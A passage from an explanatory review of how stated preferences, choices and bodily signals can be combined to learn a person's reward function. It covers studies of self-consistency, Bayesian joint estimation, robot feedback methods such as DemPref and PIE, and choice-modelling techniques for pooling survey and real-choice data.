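| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's requests in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
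| Add the person's own description of an ideal AI | +0.06 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the reasons the person gave for other choices | −0.17 |
| Add the person's stated priorities for text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a stronger pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

People differed quite a lot in how much they valued length, though a reader of the table could conclude that everyone wants the same thing. The standard deviation of that weight between people was about three quarters of its average, so if the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But most people had only about six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.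 Simulated people with real differences of the same size produced the same result, so this doesn't rule out real differences. A household robot that interacts with its owner every day would have far more data for estimating that person's weights.

### How well people agree with themselves

We can't expect two sources to agree more closely than a person agrees with herself. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline for this in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each of them talk to four versions of a language model side by side, without knowing which was which. The participants then ranked the four, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay per week for each.

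People's ratings and hypothetical payments indicated the same favourite model 72.3% of the time. Their behaviour, measured by which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to each, matched those stated favourites only about 30% to 39% of the time. With four models, unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time, so behaviour seems to have had little to do with stated preference.

However, even the ranking and the ratings, which the same people gave to the same conversations in the same sitting, matched on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Two measures can therefore differ nearly a third of the time even when both record what people say. The behavioural measures are also hard to interpret, because someone may write more to a model when she likes it or when it keeps misunderstanding her. The low figure probably reflects the limits of these measures more than any conflict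 within the participants.

Their general wishes looked much more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their own descriptions of an ideal AI from two years earlier, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. This is an easy test to pass, since few people will reject a sensible paragraph they wrote themselves, but the result makes it unlikely that changing tastes explain much of the disagreement.

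One of the four versions was trained further on each participant's own ratings from 2023, and another on everybody's ratings pooled. People rated the personal version only about 1.5 points higher, which fits the small gains in the table above. A third version received a description of the person, and people rated it below the generic model. This version also wrote the shortest answers, and Kirk and colleagues attribute most of its penalty to that, so its low rating is weak evidence against using what people say about themselves.

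### Readers who don't follow their stated tastes

In Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues' *LiteraryTaste* (2025), 60 readers filled in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then each chose the better of two short texts 100 times. The best model trained on a reader's own choices predicted that reader's other choices with about 76% accuracy. The best model that used stated tastes was about 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use.

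The gap of 14 points is probably too large. The first model was tested on groups of only ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training, and the round with the best test result was kept. If the best round was chosen separately for each group, luck could have contributed a lot to the gap. Someone guessing ten coin flips would average about 74% on the best of ten independent attempts. Successive rounds of training resemble each other, so the real inflation must be smaller. But a simpler statistical model without this selection reached only about 62% from readers' own choices, no better than the best result with stated tastes.

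Chung and colleagues offer three explanations for why readers' survey answers were only weakly related to their choices. The survey may have left out what mattered, 60 readers may be too few to learn how tastes relate to choices, or readers' stated tastes may contradict their choices. The first seems especially plausible. A reader can say that she likes crime novels and rich characters, but a 150-word extract often contains no crime and little characterization.

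### Stated interests and news clicks

News apps record everyday behaviour. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the interests selected by 698 users of a mobile news app with their clicks over six months.

Users of the app can reach an article in several ways, including headline pages, category tabs and a personal recommendation list. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But many people share the popular categories, so the figure was still 62% when Park gave each user somebody else's list of interests.

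Agreement looks much worse on Park's second measure, which compares a user's stated interests with her three most-clicked categories. It divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 with shuffled lists. But a user who selects nine interests and clicks only within three of them scores 0.33, even though every click fits what she said. Sparse data also lowers the score, and the average rose to 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks.

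About 65% of the clicks came through headline pages, so they depended partly on what the app put there. A click also records only that someone opened an article, and they may have closed it after a sentence.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked more closely at a few people. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through a mock social media feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted to see similar content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type one coin or none.

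The final 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. This can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers deliberately excluded people without one. Only four of the 38 otherwise eligible people had no gap, but the bar for a gap was low. Ten coins over eight posts is 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an even share. The researchers also judged quality mainly by outside ratings of the source's reliability, and a participant may have reacted to a post for reasons unrelated to reliability.

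Participants gave their own explanations for the disagreement. One had liked a single conspiracy post, without meaning to ask for more, and then received many similar ones. Others blamed feeds that reward engagement over quality. Larger audits of social media ranking have found a similar gap between engagement and what users say they want.

### Choosing something other than happiness

When people's words and behaviour disagree, it is often unclear whether they want two different things or just respond differently to a survey than to real life. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* by asking two questions in the same format. They described pairs of options to 2,699 people, such as a job for $80,000 with enough sleep and one for $140,000 with too little. They asked participants which option they would choose and which would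 make them happier or more satisfied. Most participants answered both questions, but some groups saw only one, to check that people weren't just repeating their first answer.

The two answers coincided 83% of the time. Random slips could account for this amount of disagreement. If people have one true favourite and each answer misses it 10% of the time, independently, the two answers will coincide 82% of the time:

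0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

But slips of this kind would produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other, and the reversals were lopsided. In a Denver waiting room, 12% of people thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but would choose the one with more money, and only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, the reversals mostly favoured that option.

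Among Cornell students, choices and predicted happiness differed most over careers. About 35% thought that following their passion would make them happier but would choose the more practical path, while 3% gave the opposite answers. Benjamin and colleagues included a choice between a free apple and a free orange to check their method, because little besides enjoyment should matter in that choice. The two answers disagreed in only 5% of cases, in no particular direction.

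They also asked some participants how each option would affect other parts of life. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choices, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain choices beyond what it could. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that such choices may not be mistakes, and that scientists may have misread what people want. That is surely the better interpretation for the student who chooses the practical career to support her parents.

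Both questions were hypothetical, so the study compares what people expect to choose with what they expect to feel. Berridge's experiments with animals compare actual pursuit with immediate reactions to taste, and show that one can change while the other stays the same. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain will starve next to food unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips normally when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine pursue sweet food more eagerly than other mice but show no more enjoyment when they taste it.

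In another experiment, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of very salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed towards it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting. An animal can therefore start to pursue something before it has any pleasant experience of it.

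These experiments establish that wanting and liking can separate, but they rely on drastic interventions and can't show how often this happens in everyday human life. Addiction is the best candidate for such a separation in humans.

### Disagreements that better measurement can reduce

*Mismatched measurement* explains part of the gap in most of these studies. Researchers can detect it by measuring the same thing differently and checking whether the gap shrinks, as it did in PRISM when Chen and colleagues replaced word counts with people's perceptions. Asking each question twice also helps. If the dieter's ratings of the same cake differ from one hour to the next, some disagreement between her ratings and her choices is inevitable and isn't evidence of conflicting desires.

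*Poor self-knowledge* is harder to separate from bad measurement, because both make a person's words poor predictors of her choices. To tell them apart, a researcher would need many choices from each person, a measure of each quality that matches how that person perceives it, and questions as concrete as the choices. If a person's statements still predict her choices badly, but her choices follow a stable pattern, she probably doesn't know what drives them. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for preferring an answer closely followed how they perceived it, but had little to do with its length or formatting. Someone may sincerely report that she chose an answer because it was informative without realising that its length made it seem so.

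Better measurement can reveal such a pattern, and it often makes sense to then show it to the person. If the dieter learns that she always chooses the sweeter of two yoghurts and simply agrees that she does, her earlier statement was a mistake. If she says she wishes she didn't, the disagreement has a different cause.

Researchers can measure the effect of *hypothetical answers* by offering the same options to two random groups and telling only one group that its members will receive what they pick. Any systematic difference is then due to the stakes. PRISM-X didn't do this for its payments, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their job choices. They also point out that the real choice isn't always the better evidence, since temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family can distort it. Adjusting every hypothetical answer towards real behaviour can therefore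 introduce errors, for example when a dieter resolves to avoid cake but gives in to temptation.

People may also *wish to look good*. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question but varying who will see the answer, for instance by making it anonymous for half the participants. If the dieter praises salad to her doctor but not on an anonymous form, the form is probably closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues, in the news-feed study, tried to reduce this pressure by asking participants to design a feed for an invented person. That may well make participants more candid about what a good feed should contain, but their answers no longer measure what they want for themselves. The wish to look good also affects behaviour, because people choose books, cars and desserts with an audience in mind.

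### Disagreements that need a value judgement

A *failure of self-control* shows up as a pattern over time. A dieter plans in the afternoon to skip the cake, eats it when it is in front of her and regrets it the next morning. To identify this pattern, researchers need to know what she chose in advance, what she chose in the moment and how she judged it later. The evidence is stronger if she will give something up to restrict her own options, for instance by paying for a room without a minibar. A single change of mind isn't enough, because she may have learned something new, such as that the cake was homemade.

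Benjamin and colleagues asked people which option they would choose and which one they would want themselves to choose. A difference between those two answers is some evidence of a self-control problem, but a difference between choice and expected happiness could equally come from caring about one's family.

None of this data can show that the afternoon plan should count for more than the evening choice. Most people would probably favour the plan when someone is trying to give up heroin. The answer is less clear when someone regularly plans to work in the evening but enjoys dinner with friends instead. Calling either the plan or the choice a failure assumes that the other should count for more, so researchers should state that judgement openly rather than build it into the formula for how people choose.

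A person has a *real inner conflict* when she knows the facts, understands herself reasonably well, answers in private and still wants incompatible things. The evidence would be that the disagreement persists across repeated measurements and that she endorses something on both sides. The dieter may care about her health and also think that a life without birthday cake would be a poor one. More observations would describe this conflict more precisely but would not resolve it.

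The sources can also disagree when a person feels no inner conflict. The student who chooses the practical career may be fully content with less happiness and more security. Her choice and her expected happiness still imply different rewards for the same future, and someone has to decide which of them the reward function should represent.

Researchers can identify real conflict only by ruling out the other causes, so they will find too much of it when their measurements are poor. Bodily signals could in principle help, for example by showing whether the dieter enjoys the cake she says she regrets. But their link to what people say is uncertain, and choice modellers have found that skin conductance does not always match how satisfied people say they are. Bodily signals may also be hard to collect outside a laboratory. Participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues considered six ways to personalise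 an AI. They found using physiological responses among the least acceptable, and asking people directly for their preferences among the most.

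## How can one reward function be fitted to several sources at once?

An analyst can combine a person's statements, choices and bodily reactions even when they differ. In *joint estimation*, the analyst looks for the single reward function that makes all the data together most probable. Each source has its own observation model, and all the models depend on the same unknown reward.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

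The analyst starts with a *prior*, which gives each candidate reward function R a probability before any data come in. The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability of the data if that candidate is the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of each candidate after the data:

P(R | statements, choices, signals) ∝ P(R) × P(statements, choices, signals | R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results at the end to make them add up to 1. The last factor is awkward, because it is the probability of three very different kinds of data occurring together. It becomes manageable if the sources are *independent given the reward*. This means that someone who already knew Alice's reward function couldn't predict her choices any better by also hearing her statements. The factor then splits into three:

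P(R | statements, choices, signals) ∝ P(R) × P(statements | R) × P(choices | R) × P(signals | R)

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, gives this formula for three ways of teaching a robot arm. A person can guide the arm through the whole task, push it to correct part of a movement, or rank movements they have watched. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so programs that train a neural network on several sources usually add up one error term per source.

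Statements and choices will normally agree even if they are independent given the reward, because both depend on what the person wants. The independence assumption fails when something other than the reward links them. For example, a dieter who has told her friends she won't eat cake may skip it just to be consistent. The formula would then count her announcement twice, making the posterior too narrow.

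### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a general way to write these likelihoods, called *reward-rational choice*. They treat every piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, even if the person doesn't think of it as a choice. Each option stands for a *trajectory*, or series of states. The probability of a piece of feedback then follows the same formula as the dieter's decision about the cake, with each option's reward equal to the reward of its trajectory.

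Only the set of options changes from one kind of feedback to another. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) gives the sets for several kinds, including these three.

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the robot could follow | The one the person shows |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The one she picks |
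| Correction | Every change she could make to the robot's trajectory | The robot's trajectory with her change |

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm sideways. This model treats the push as a choice among all the changes she could have made, so the robot should infer that the new path is better than the others she could have pushed it onto. A comparison gives less information because it ranks one trajectory against only one other.

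The option set, like β, is an assumption. For a demonstration, it usually contains far too many options to sum over, so programs use a sample of alternatives. Mehta and Losey randomly bend the demonstrated path slightly and train the reward function to score the original above the bent copies. Metz and colleagues compare demonstrations with the behaviour of a program that acts at random, because this worked better than using other imperfect behaviour. Comparisons with random behaviour probably help the reward function capture the general aim of a task, while comparisons with slightly bent paths help it capture the finer details.

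Some evidence fits reward-rational choice badly. In the version by Metz and colleagues, a rating stands for the trajectory the person rated, whatever number she gave it, so the choice formula would make every number equally likely. They instead train the reward function to match the number itself, and an ordered logit would be another option. Bodily signals fit even less well, because people don't choose how much they sweat. These signals need a measurement model, such as the straight line described earlier. The product formula works with both choice models and measurement models, so reward-rational choice can supply some of its factors and other models the rest.

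### Alice, cake and toast

A small example shows how much the result can depend on β, the assumed rationality. Alice's reward for cake minus her reward for toast is −1, 0 or +1, and the analyst initially treats each value as equally likely. She picks cake 8 times out of 10, and once says she prefers toast. The analyst sets β to 2 for her choices and tries both 1 and 5 for her statement.

If the gap is +1, she picks cake with probability 0.881 each time, so the likelihood of her choices is 0.881⁸ × 0.119² = 0.0051. If the gap is 0, it is 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0010. (The number of possible orders of the ten choices is the same for every gap and cancels out.)

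| Gap (cake minus toast) | Likelihood of the choices | Likelihood of the statement, β = 1 | Likelihood of the statement, β = 5 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.0051 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0.00000003 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the analyst assumes a rationality of 1 for the statement, he concludes that Alice probably prefers cake. If he assumes 5, he is 93% sure that she is indifferent, even though neither source suggests this on its own. Her choices alone would give +1 a probability of 84%, and her statement alone, at a rationality of 5, would give −1 a probability of 66%.

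The model infers indifference because that is the least bad explanation of what Alice says and does. A person who preferred cake by one point and spoke with a rationality of 5 would claim to prefer toast less than 1% of the time. An indifferent person would have about a 5% chance of picking cake at least eight times out of ten. The model cannot represent Alice wanting cake while approving of toast, so it has to treat her statement, her choices or both as errors.

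Allowing only three values exaggerates the effect. If the gap can be any number and the analyst initially treats all values as equally likely, the most probable gap based on the choices alone is 0.69. Adding the statement lowers it to 0.60 at a rationality of 1 and to 0.23 at a rationality of 5. With a gap of 0.23, Alice would pick cake about 61% of the time, which still matches neither her choices nor her statement.

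More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem. With ten times as many choices and statements in the same proportions, the three-value model at a rationality of 5 gives odds of more than 300 billion to one in favor of indifference over a liking for cake. An analyst who looks only at the posterior would see great certainty and no sign of conflict.

### The cost of a wrong rationality parameter

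In Candon, Zhang and colleagues' *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a robot learns from two sources while it makes pizza with a person. The robot fetches ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. Both know which ingredients to use, but only the person knows how she wants the work done, such as putting cheese on before sauce or having no more than two ingredients on the table at once. Eight numbers, or weights, describe these preferences.

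Their method, PIE, treats everything the person does as *implicit feedback*. When she adds the cheese, for example, that counts as a preference for that action over the others open to her. She can also give *explicit feedback* by pressing a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action. Approval means that the action was better than the alternatives, while disapproval means only that one of the alternatives would have been better, so disapproval usually gives less information. PIE multiplies the likelihoods of all these events and searches for the weights that maximize the product.

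Candon and colleagues first tested PIE on 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the estimated and true weights. Averaged over three levels of rationality, the error was 0.15 with both sources, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The robot that used both sources also received more data, so its lower error doesn't show that the sources complement each other.

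The error in this test was largest, at 0.44, when the robot learned from buttons alone and assumed a rationality of 0.1. The simulated people always pressed the correct button, so the robot was treating perfect feedback as almost random.

In a second test, the robot sometimes assumed the wrong rationality value for the person's actions. This raised the error in most cases, most clearly when the true value was 1 but the robot assumed 10. A robot that overestimates rationality treats every mistake as deliberate, while underestimating it mostly wastes information, which more data can partly make up for. The assumed rationality of the button presses mattered less. The average error was 0.10 with an assumed value of 10, which was close to the true value, and 0.12 with an assumed value of 1.

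Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. They found that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage the learned reward, and recommended estimating the rationality parameter from data for each kind of feedback instead of one default value for all. There is a strong case for separate values, because moving a robot arm through a whole task is much harder than saying which of two movements looks better, so demonstrations should contain more accidental mistakes. Choice modellers estimate similar scale parameters when they pool surveys with real choices.

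Estimating the parameter is easiest when the reward is already known. Candon and colleagues had 21 real people each make a practice pizza under a simple, known preference before making three more. They used the practice pizza to estimate how reliable each person's actions and button presses were. A household robot would rarely get such a practice round. If Alice's analyst instead estimated the reliability of her statement from the conflicting data, the best fit would treat the statement as noise because there are ten choices and only one statement.

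| With 21 people | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 0.85 | 36% |
| Actions alone | 0.91 | 33% |
| Buttons alone | 1.01 | 47% |

The overall difference in error between the three conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. On the more practical measure, actions alone did slightly better than both sources together. Participants had picked their preference from a list, and the experimenter had checked that they understood it. The study therefore tested whether a robot can recover a rule that people have agreed to follow, so what they wanted was unlikely to conflict with what they approved of.

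PIE also assumes that the same weights explain how a person acts and how she wants the robot to act. That is plausible for the order of pizza toppings but not for everything. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that combined their driving with their ratings of its driving would then face Alice's problem.

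### Watching first and asking afterwards

The algorithm by Bıyık and colleagues, called DemPref, uses one source to decide what to ask of another. They assume that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features:

reward = ω₁ × feature 1 + ω₂ × feature 2 + …

For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from other cars. The robot is given the features and has to learn the weights ω.

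1. A person gives a few demonstrations. The robot multiplies their likelihoods by a prior over the weights, and the result is its starting belief.
2. The robot picks a small set of trajectories, often two, and asks which one the person prefers.
3. It multiplies its belief by the likelihood of her answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until another answer is no longer worth her time.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations give a rough picture of the whole reward function, while answers to comparison questions give precise but narrow information. An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit. They also prove that collecting the demonstrations first is the most efficient order, because the person chooses the demonstrations and the robot can then adapt its questions to whatever they left unclear. The order affects only which questions the robot asks. For the same set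 of data, the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order.

The robot also needs to ask questions that people can answer. If it thinks the right speed for joining a motorway lies between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking whether 24.9 is better than 25.1 would split the range in half, but no human could tell the difference. DemPref looks for questions with the largest expected information gain. Mehta and Losey, who adopt this rule, explain that it favours pairs of trajectories where each candidate reward function scores one clearly higher than the other, but the candidates differ on which one. For the dieter, a choice between a large slice of cake and a bowl of fruit would be better than one between two slices that differ by a gram.

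The formula for the starting belief looks questionable because it leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, which compares a demonstration with the other trajectories the person could have shown. That denominator depends on the weights, so it doesn't cancel. Without it, a feature that is high on every possible route will seem desirable merely because it is high on the demonstrated one. For example, if every route to the fridge passes the cake, the robot might conclude that the dieter likes walking past cake. Later answers can correct this, but the starting belief also influences which questions the robot asks.

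Bıyık and colleagues tested DemPref in simulations and in two studies with people and a Fetch robot arm. They report that it learned more efficiently than methods that used only one source, and that people preferred it.

### Whether more kinds of feedback help

Mehta and Losey made a fairer comparison than the pizza simulation, because they gave every version of their program the same amount of feedback, six pieces. Fifteen simulated people each taught a robot arm to carry a cup. In one task the arm had to keep the cup close to the table, and in another it had to keep the cup away from a laptop. One version of the program got six demonstrations, for example, and another got three demonstrations and three corrections. Only one version got all three kinds of feedback, with two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The researchers measured *regret*, which is how much less true reward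 the robot's path earned than the best possible path. The version with all three kinds had significantly lower regret than every version with one or two.

Part of this advantage may come from timing. The robot received all the demonstrations before it learned anything, but each correction was a response to what it had learned so far. Versions that used corrections alone, or corrections with demonstrations, also did better than the other versions with one or two kinds of feedback. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for the value of feedback that reacts to the robot's mistakes as for the value of varied feedback.

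They then tested the program with 15 real people, five on each of three tasks. It had lower regret than all three rival programs when the task was to keep away from the person, and lower regret than two of them on the other two tasks. However, the rivals used different learning methods, and the study didn't include a version of the program that learned from fewer kinds of feedback. The results are therefore evidence for the program as a whole, but they can't show how much combining the sources contributed.

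The product formula can go wrong when a feature that people care about is missing. In a further simulation by Mehta and Losey, a robot arm moved around a table with a bowl and a ball on it, and 500 simulated people cared to different degrees about its distance from the bowl, its distance from the ball and its height above the table. DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's program when it had all three features. When they removed one, DemPref got worse as people answered more questions, because it attributed answers about the missing feature to the other two. Their own program, which learns its reward with a neural network instead of a list of features, ended up ahead. Similarly, if the dieter eats cake only when her sister has baked it, a household robot with features only for sugar and price would misinterpret her words and her behaviour in the same way, and the agreement between the two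 sources would make the mistake look well supported.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared more kinds of feedback than anyone else discussed here. They used ten standard test environments, among them simulated walking and running robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. Each environment has a known reward, from which they generated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
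- comparisons of two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations by well-trained programs
- corrections, in which such a program does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations
- comparisons of two such descriptions

They produced about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, trained a separate reward function on each kind, and then trained an agent on each reward function. The two kinds of description usually did best, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Comparisons, the most common kind of feedback in practice, were not generally the best. Descriptions also worked well with added noise. They may have done well partly because the simulation gave each one the average true reward of a group of situations, a precision no human could match over 10,000 descriptions.

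Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the outputs of separately trained reward functions. In another version, they gave less weight to a reward function where its predictions were uncertain. Both methods differ from multiplying likelihoods, which trains a single reward function on all the data. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, some combinations of fewer kinds did better than all six.

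Averaging gave mixed results even though all six kinds ultimately came from the same reward, and none of the simulated people craved one thing while approving of another. There is therefore little reason to expect it to handle real conflicts. Weighting by uncertainty is unlikely to fix this, since a source with a consistent bias can produce a reward function that is wrong with low uncertainty.

They also found that a learned reward function could correlate closely with the true one and still train a poor agent. On a simulated humanoid, however, agents came close to expert performance with reward functions that correlated only weakly with the true one. This fits the earlier point that many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. It also means that a robot's good performance is weak evidence that its reward function describes what a person feels or values in each state.

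### When a second source reduces ambiguity

More data can make an estimate less noisy, but some ambiguities would remain even with unlimited data, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same data. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone if the sources are *incomparable*, meaning that each distinguishes some pair of reward functions that the other does not.

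For example, using both Alice's comparisons and her everyday behaviour helps because each can reveal something about her rewards that the other can't. Suppose she compares short stretches of behaviour and never makes a mistake. Her answers reveal whether she gets a bonus for walking into the kitchen, which her everyday behaviour can't show if she loses the same amount on the way out. But they can't reveal the size of her rewards, because doubling all of them would leave every answer the same. Her everyday behaviour is noisy, so how often she slips reveals the size if the rationality parameter for that behaviour is known.

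If one source can already tell apart all the reward functions that a second source can, the second adds nothing in the long run. This would happen if Alice's comparisons were noisy in exactly the way the standard formula assumes. With enough repetitions, the frequency of her mistakes would also reveal the size of her rewards. Comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, including an empty one, would then determine the reward of everything that can happen. Demonstrations could still reduce the noise in a small data set.

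Skalse and colleagues caution that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. A second environment may therefore be more useful than a second kind of feedback. The theorem also assumes that a single reward function produces all the data, so its guarantee doesn't cover a case like Alice's, where her words and choices may come from different wishes.

### Where bodily signals would fit

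None of these studies used bodily signals. The "physical interaction" in Mehta and Losey's title means pushing and guiding a robot arm. The implicit feedback in PIE consists of deliberate actions, though Candon and colleagues mention that others have used facial expressions and EEG. Metz and colleagues simulated all their feedback, Bıyık and colleagues used demonstrations and comparisons, and the theorem by Skalse and colleagues is purely mathematical. So the evidence that joint estimation works comes entirely from what people do and say, or from simulations of it.

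Adding a signal to the formula is simple in principle. The analyst uses the straight-line model with the reward as the latent state, and multiplies the product by the probability of Alice's pulse readings. Her choices and statements help to determine the reward in the states they cover, which in turn helps to determine the model's coefficient. Her pulse can then contribute an estimate of the reward in states where she has made no choices or statements.

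However, sensors produce far more data than people do, and neighbouring readings are rarely independent. Suppose each pulse reading favours toast over cake by odds of only 1.2 to 1. Seventy independent readings would favour toast by about 350,000 to 1, enough to outweigh Alice's ten choices, which favour cake by about 160,000 to 1. But if all seventy came from the same minute of nervousness, they should count for little more than one reading. An analyst who multiplies their odds as if they were independent gives the pulse a large influence merely because the sensor records often.

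A decoder trained on Alice's own ratings would cause similar double counting if the analyst also multiplied in those ratings. To avoid this, the analyst would need to model how the decoder's output and the ratings depend on each other, or use a decoder trained without her ratings.

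## How do choice modellers pool surveys, choices and bodily signals?

Since about 1990, transport researchers have been fitting single models to both surveys and real choices, usually to forecast how many people would use a new train line or switch to a new kind of car. More recently, some have added bodily signals. These researchers call the reward of an option its *utility* and calculate it from *attributes* such as price and travel time. Each attribute has a *taste*, a number for how much people care about it.

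### Why economists pool hypothetical and real choices

Suppose a city wants to know how much commuters would pay to save ten minutes. Ticket sales are a poor guide because fast trains usually cost more than slow ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of price and speed. Sales also provide no data on unbuilt lines. A survey can vary price and time independently and describe trains that don't exist. But people often don't do what they said they would, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) write in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* that economists long saw this bias as a reason to avoid such surveys, except to value things like natural and cultural sites.

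In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa showed how to estimate a single model from hypothetical and real choices together. The model uses the same tastes for both data sets but a different amount of noise for each, so the survey can help separate the effect of price from that of time. Analysts usually give each data set its own constants too, which capture how popular an option is for reasons outside the listed attributes. They forecast with the noise and constants from the real choices to keep the forecast close to what people actually do.

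### Taste times scale

Choice modellers use the same choice formula as before, which they call the *logit* model. Their name for the multiplier β is the *scale*, so the scale is the rationality parameter under another name. Choices reveal only a product:

estimated coefficient = scale × taste

The ratio of two coefficients is more informative, because the scale cancels out. Here are invented coefficients for a survey and for two possible sets of real choices.

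| | Survey | Real choices, case A | Real choices, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, per pound | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Travel time, per minute | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Value of saving one minute | 20p | 20p | 40p |

In case A, both coefficients are half as large as in the survey. People make the same trade-off between money and time, but their real choices are noisier. For example, if the bus is £3 cheaper but five minutes slower than the train, the survey model predicts that 69% of people will take the bus, while the model for real choices predicts 60%.

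In case B, people would pay twice as much to save a minute as they said they would, and a change of scale can't explain that. But the coefficients don't show which taste differs. People might care half as much about money as in the survey, with the same scale, or twice as much about time, with half the scale.

The two fields also interpret the noise differently. A low rationality parameter suggests that people make many mistakes, whereas choice modellers usually attribute the noise to whatever the analyst hasn't recorded, such as a rough road or a passenger playing loud music. Real choices may have a lower scale than survey choices because a real bus ride has many more attributes than a row in a questionnaire. If the dieter's choices look erratic to a household robot, she may be responding to things it doesn't measure.

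### Testing whether only the scale differs

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether two data sets differ only in scale. It uses the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the likelihood, which is negative for choices and closer to zero when the fit is better. With the two attributes above, the test works as follows.

1. Fit the survey and the real choices separately, with four coefficients in total.
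2. Fit both data sets together with shared tastes, but let the data determine the ratio between the two scales. This model has only three free numbers.
3. Work out how far the log-likelihood has fallen, and double it. If the tastes really are the same, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.
4. If the result is below 3.84, fit the data once more with equal scales and compare this fit with the one from step 2 in the same way.

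Suppose the separate fits have log-likelihoods of −500 and −300, which add up to −800. If the model with shared tastes reaches −800.6, twice the drop is 1.2, so the analyst can keep the shared tastes. If also requiring equal scales lowers the log-likelihood to −809, twice the further drop is 16.8, which is strong evidence that the scales differ. But if the model with shared tastes had reached only −806, twice the drop would have been 12, which is evidence against shared tastes. Pooling all the coefficients anyway would give estimates that describe neither data set well.

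The test needs at least two attributes. In the example of Alice, who picked cake but said she preferred toast, the only number to compare is the gap between cake and toast, and any difference in the size of that gap could be a difference in scale. Scale can't explain opposite signs, because it has to be positive. The best a pooled model can do with them is push the scale of one source towards zero, which treats that source as noise. An analyst who sees an estimated scale near zero should therefore check whether that source is noisy or contradicts the other one.

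The test can easily miss real differences in taste when there is little data, and it will detect differences too small to matter when there is a lot. It also can't show which data set is better evidence of what people want.

### Using answers to sort people

Pooling this way assumes a close link between what people say and what they do, since at least some tastes must be the same in both. Méango and colleagues describe other methods that also assume a specific link. One, for example, assumes that people's answers differ from their actions only because they were misinformed. Most of these methods also require *matched* data, meaning answers and actions from the same people.

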